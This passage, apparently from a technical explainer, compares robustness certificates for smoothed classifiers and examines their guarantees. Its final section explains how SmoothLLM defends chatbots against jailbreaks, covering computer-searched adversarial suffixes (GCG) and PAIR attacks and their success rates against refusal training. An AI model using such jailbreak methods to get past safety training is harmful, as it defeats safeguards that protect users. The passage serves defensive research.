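The noisy values differ only for the splitting point of 0.375, which lies between the two brightness levels. For the other four splitting points, f receives the same value whether or not the attacker changed the pixel.

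Levine and Feizi make all the splitting points depend on one number, because independent splitting points would give an image with d pixel values 5^d noisy versions. They fix an offset for each pixel before using the classifier, then step a base value through its five possibilities. Each pixel's splitting point is the base value plus that pixel's offset, wrapping around at the end of the range. The image then has only five noisy versions, and each pixel has each splitting point in exactly one of them.

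Raising or lowering one pixel by one level changes exactly one of the five noisy images. Changes totaling two levels, on one pixel or two, affect at most two of the images. If f gives all five the same label, that label keeps at least three votes after any such change, so g's answer provably stays the same. A three-level change could alter three votes and change g's answer.

For the general formula, let w be the width of the range that the splitting points cover, 1.25 in the example. Changes with a total size of t can alter at most a share t/w of the votes, so g's answer is constant as long as t is below

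w(p_A − p_B)/2.

In the example, this gives 0.625 for a unanimous vote. The largest possible change below that is 0.5, or two levels. Because p_A and p_B are exact counts, the method can also certify a class with less than half the votes, where CERTIFY would abstain.

A deployed system can compute g's answer exactly by running f on the same noisy images. Unlike a vote with fixed Gaussian noise, this vote has a certificate, because most noisy versions of the altered image are identical to those of the original, and f gives identical images the same label. The proof holds for any offsets, so knowing them doesn't help an attacker against a certified image.

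### Why this doesn't work for Gaussian noise

The certificate measures a perturbation by ℓ1 distance, the sum of its absolute changes, instead of by Euclidean distance. It covers only altered images whose pixel values lie on the brightness scale, a mild restriction because all stored images satisfy it.

The ℓ1 and Euclidean lengths of the same perturbation can differ greatly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation spread evenly over all of them has an ℓ1 length about 55 times its Euclidean length. An ℓ1 radius of 4 therefore protects against all perturbations only up to a Euclidean length of about 0.07.

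Gaussian noise has too many possible values to try them all. Making the noise depend on one shared number doesn't work either, because the proof fails for noise that is added to the image. Levine and Feizi show this with an example in which two pixels receive the same random amount. The base classifier returns class 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same amount to both pixels doesn't change their difference, which is 0.6 for the image (0.8, 0.2) and 0.2 for (0.6, 0.4). Class 1 therefore gets every vote for the first image and none for the second.

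Both pixels receive the same noise, so it cancels when f compares them. The example uses uniform noise, but shared Gaussian noise would also cancel. The half-space argument behind Theorem 1 requires noise along the direction of the perturbation, and shared noise has no component in the direction that raises one pixel and lowers the other.

Levine and Feizi mention one deterministic method for Euclidean distance. It dates from 2020, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It can smooth only a small internal layer of the network, and its designers thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Whether a method like splitting noise could work for Euclidean distance was an open question in 2021.

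The gains were large for ℓ1 distance. Real images have 255 steps between black and white, so the full vote takes about 3,090 runs of f at the strongest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds with 100,000 copies under uniform random noise. At an ℓ1 radius of 4, the deterministic method certified the correct label for 36% of the images and the random one for 27%. Exact counting accounts for part of this difference, but at high noise levels more of it came from the base classifier, which was more accurate on split images than on images with uniform noise.

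### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

Since nobody can count the Gaussian vote exactly, several methods from 2026 approximate it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates an approximate distribution of the network's outputs under noise, in four steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and calculate how its features, the numbers that feed its last layer, respond to tiny changes in the image.
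2. Assume that the features respond to the full noise in the same straight-line way, and treat the last layer's weights as slightly uncertain too. This gives an approximately Gaussian distribution for the class scores.
3. Replace that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often the leading class has the largest entry, and turn the count into a radius with the Clopper–Pearson bound and σΦ⁻¹(p_low).

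The draws in step 4 take almost no compute because they don't involve the network. But the Clopper–Pearson bound now bounds a probability under the Dirichlet distribution, not the p_A in the definition of g. The stated failure probability of 0.001 therefore accounts only for chance in drawing the lists, not for the error in the approximation, which drawing more lists wouldn't reduce.

The paper proves a theorem about the approximation, which bounds the difference between the distributions in steps 2 and 3 when the scores vary little under noise. The bound contains an unspecified constant and is not used to calculate the radius. The theorem also does not cover the straight-line assumption in step 2, which the paper justifies for small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has a Euclidean length of about 28.

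The earlier "toaster" example shows why this gap matters. The smoothed classifier g returns "hummingbird" there, but the formula uses only the features of the network f and their slope at the photograph itself, where f returns "toaster". No calculation from this local information can certify g for every possible f.

The published results also suggest that the formula doesn't measure g. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified the correct label for 8.4% of the images with no minimum radius, while the formula did so for 85.4%. At a radius of 1.0, the figures were 0% and 75.2%. That radius requires a p_A of at least 97.7%, and a vote over 100,000 noisy copies would easily detect a majority that large.

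If both results come from the same network, as the experimental set-up suggests, most of the formula's estimates of p_A must be far too high. The 85.4% may be closer to a measure of the base network's accuracy on clean images. These figures are better read as a reason to distrust the approximation than as an improvement in certified robustness, which is how the paper presents them.

Certification time fell from 9.8 seconds per image to 0.7 on CIFAR-10, and from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, the time for one compact network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

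### Measuring a surrogate's error

*RRISE* also replaces the noisy copies with an approximation, a second network called a surrogate that predicts the vote shares from the clean image. But it measures the surrogate's error before relying on its predictions.

To create the training data, the researchers run f on up to 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and record the share of votes for each class. They then copy f and retrain the last part of the copy to reproduce these shares. This copy is the surrogate, and its largest output is its estimate of p_A.

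Calibration uses a separate set of images from the same source as the images the system will process. For each one, the researchers sample noisy copies and calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true probability of the surrogate's chosen class. Subtracting this bound from the surrogate's estimate gives the overshoot. The system then lowers all future estimates by a fixed offset large enough to cover most of the overshoots.

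Suppose we use conformal calibration with 99 calibration images and set the offset to the 75th smallest overshoot. A new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its overshoot exceeds the offset with probability at most 25%. If the offset is 0.04 and the surrogate's estimate for a new image is 0.95, the system uses 0.91 as its lower bound. At σ = 0.25, this correction reduces the certified radius from 0.41 to 0.34.

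The lowered estimate is at most p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the failure probability of each Clopper–Pearson bound and γ is the share of overshoots that the offset may miss. This probability is over the random choice of the calibration images, the calibration noise and the new image. CERTIFY's guarantee in Proposition 2, by contrast, holds for any fixed image.

In the main experiments, β + γ was 0.25, the same as the failure probability of the sampling methods used for comparison. This is 250 times the usual 0.001. A surrogate would need at least 999 calibration images to reach a γ of 0.001, and with exactly 999 the offset would be the largest overshoot among them.

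At the 25% level, the surrogate certified nearly as many images as sampling did. The figures below are the shares of test images classified correctly with a positive certified radius.

| Dataset | 10,000 noisy copies per image | One run of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

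Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computing, so it saves time overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images. Compared with sampling methods that stop early, it saved time on CIFAR-10 only after about 200,000 images.

The certificate still applies to g, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer. If the lowered estimate for x is correct and above one half, g returns the surrogate's class at x throughout the certified ball. The surrogate itself may return a different class at x + δ. It is an ordinary network that runs once without noise, so an attacker can search directly for a perturbation that changes its answer.

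Calibration doesn't help against such an attack, because an image designed to mislead the surrogate is not a random draw from the same source as the calibration images. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee requires inputs to come from that source, and recommends monitoring or recalibrating the system if its inputs change. The certificate helps estimate how robust g is on ordinary images, but it isn't enough to protect a system that runs only the surrogate.

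### Each input or the average input

A guarantee for each input also holds on average. If CERTIFY issues a false certificate for any given image with probability at most 5%, then its average failure rate over any collection of images is at most 5%. The reverse is not true, because an average failure rate of 5% could mean that CERTIFY fails on every image 5% of the time, or that it fails every time on 5% of the images.

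Suppose 5% of the images that a system receives show ambulances. An average guarantee of 95% could hold even if the system wrongly certified every ambulance, and an attacker who can choose which images to submit would submit ambulances. If the method is deterministic, repeating the certification wouldn't expose the problem, since it would give the same answer each time.

Failures can also differ in size. With 10,000 noisy copies, CERTIFY rarely overestimates p_A by more than about a percentage point, even at a failure probability of 25%. A surrogate's error has no such limit on images where its offset is too small.

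### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* offers an average guarantee that accounts for attacks. The paper calls it marginal, the statistical term for a probability averaged over inputs. The method replaces CERTIFY with a simple proxy test that adds noise to the image once, runs the network once and approves the image if the top score exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold for a chosen radius r, the researchers run ordinary smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images. An image with a true certificate cannot be a false approval, so they count only the uncertified images that the proxy would approve. They choose the lowest threshold at which this count plus one, divided by the number of calibration images plus one, stays below a set limit.

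The limit must leave room for an attacker who moves an image to raise the proxy's chance of approving it. The half-space formula bounds this effect. For a final error rate of α, the limit during calibration is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.41% for a radius of 0.5 and 0.083% for a radius of 0.75. Because 1 is added to the count, meeting the 0.083% limit requires at least about 1,200 calibration images, even if the proxy never approves an uncertified image. This is why the standard method has no result at 0.75 in the next table, which gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

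| Radius | Ordinary smoothing | Proxy | Error rate of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | – | – |

The marginal guarantee limits the average rate at which the proxy approves an image whose label an attack has changed. The average is over the clean images, the calibration set and the noise, and the limit holds even if the attacker picks the worst perturbation within the radius for each image. The paper states that the error rate can exceed α for a particular image, class or calibration set. In one experiment with a larger network, the measured rate was 5.79%, above the 5% limit, which the paper attributes to an unlucky calibration set.

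Ordinary smoothing used 2,000 noisy copies per image in this experiment. The proxy needs one, but the system still takes its label from a vote over 50 more, so the total is 51. The proof treats this label as g's, but the vote, like any deployed vote, can produce a different label when the leading class has only a small majority.

A system can also use the proxy as a first filter and run the full certificate only when the proxy rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this took 829 runs per image on average and approved 72.35% of the images, compared with 70.06% for the full certificate alone. The difference equals the 2.29% error rate in the table, so that rate seems to count every image that only the proxy approved, including some that may be robust. The filter saves time, but it replaces a guarantee for each input with one that holds only on average.

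The method was also tested on a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. For attacks that insert one word or word fragment, certified accuracy fell from 84.7% with the full certificate to 66.3% with the proxy.

### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies voting to chatbots. Companies train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. One kind of jailbreak adds a suffix of odd-looking characters, found by computer search, to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues noticed that such suffixes often stop working when a few of their characters change.

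The defence makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random. The model answers every copy, and a separate program judges whether each answer is harmful. The system takes a majority vote of these judgements, counting a tie as harmless, and returns one of the answers that agree with the result.

Robey and colleagues calculate the probability that the system returns a harmless answer to a jailbreak. They assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. Under this assumption, each copy is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "harmless" with some probability s, and

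P(harmless answer) = the sum of C(N, t) × s^t × (1 − s)^(N − t) over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

In the paper's example, the prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and the replacements come from an alphabet of 100 characters. If the defence replaces 5% of the prompt, it picks 8 characters. Suppose k = 5. The chances that exactly 5, 6, 7 or 8 of the picked characters lie in the suffix are 27.1%, 17.2%, 6.1% and 0.9%, which add up to 51.3%. Each replacement has a 1% chance of matching the old character, which lowers s to 49.9%.

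With ten copies, the defence succeeds if at least five answers are harmless. Putting s = 0.499 into the sum gives a probability of 62%, which is above one half only because ties count as harmless. The next table gives the results for other values of k and for replacing 10% of the characters.

| k | One copy, 5% replaced | Vote of ten, 5% replaced | One copy, 10% replaced | Vote of ten, 10% replaced |
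|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 62% | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 0.8% | below 0.01% | 78.0% | 99.0% |

With ten copies, voting helps only if a single copy has more than about a 42% chance of being harmless. For a suffix with k = 8 and 5% of the characters replaced, voting does worse than using a single copy.

This probability is over the random changes that the running system makes to the prompt, as it is for PREDICT. It therefore applies directly to the deployed system rather than to an ideal classifier g. But it applies separately to each call, so an attacker can gain by submitting the same prompt repeatedly, as with any vote that draws new noise for each call.

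The larger difference from CERTIFY is in what the guarantee assumes. Theorem 1 holds for every base classifier and every perturbation within the radius, whereas the SmoothLLM result applies to one given suffix and assumes that k is known. The defender knows neither the suffix nor k, and an attacker can look for suffixes with a larger k. The formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires k to be no larger than the number of characters replaced. If k were larger, no copy could stop the attack.

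Robey and colleagues call k-instability a "simplifying" assumption and support it with an experiment on two models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes found by the GCG search method jailbroke Vicuna 98% of the time and Llama 2 51% of the time. For some types of random change, altering 10% of each suffix reduced the success rate to below 1%. The suffixes were therefore fragile on average, but k-instability requires a sharp threshold for each one.

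*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) keeps the same vote and proposes a probabilistic certificate for it. Under a softer assumption, one attack in ten might still work after eight or more characters change. With 10% of the prompt replaced, this would lower the defense's success probability for k = 8 from 99.0% to 95.4%. The guarantee is weaker but still holds, as long as someone can estimate the one-in-ten figure for the attacks that matter.

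Attacks written in ordinary language are a bigger problem, because a few typing errors don't change the meaning of a sentence. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that k then exceeds the number of replaced characters, so the probability that a copy stops the attack falls towards zero. In Robey and colleagues' own tests, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of one such attack, PAIR, on Vicuna and GPT-4. With more than six copies, it reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. A version of GCG that they adapted to the defence did no better than the original.

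Replacing characters also makes ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters replaced, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote is harmless. The formula doesn't cover this variant. For a k-unstable suffix, the unaltered prompt jailbreaks the model by definition, so the variant would return the harmful answer whenever the vote is harmless. Robey and colleagues report similar robustness for the variant, which is hard to reconcile with this description.

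### The guarantees side by side

| Method | What is random | What it assumes | Which classifier it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | The noise drawn to certify one fixed input | Independent, exactly Gaussian noise | g |
| Deterministic smoothing | Nothing | Pixel values on a fixed scale; ℓ1 perturbations | g, which is also the deployed classifier |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | Draws from an approximate distribution | The approximation matches the network's behaviour under noise | Only the approximation, although the radius is stated for g |
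| *RRISE* surrogate | The calibration images and their noise, and the new input | New inputs resemble the calibration images | g; the surrogate's answer only at the clean input |
| Proxy certificate | The calibration images, the clean input and the noise | Clean inputs resemble the calibration images; the full certificates are true | g, on average over inputs |
| SmoothLLM | The changes made to the prompt in each call | The suffix is k-unstable with a known k | The deployed vote, for one given suffix |
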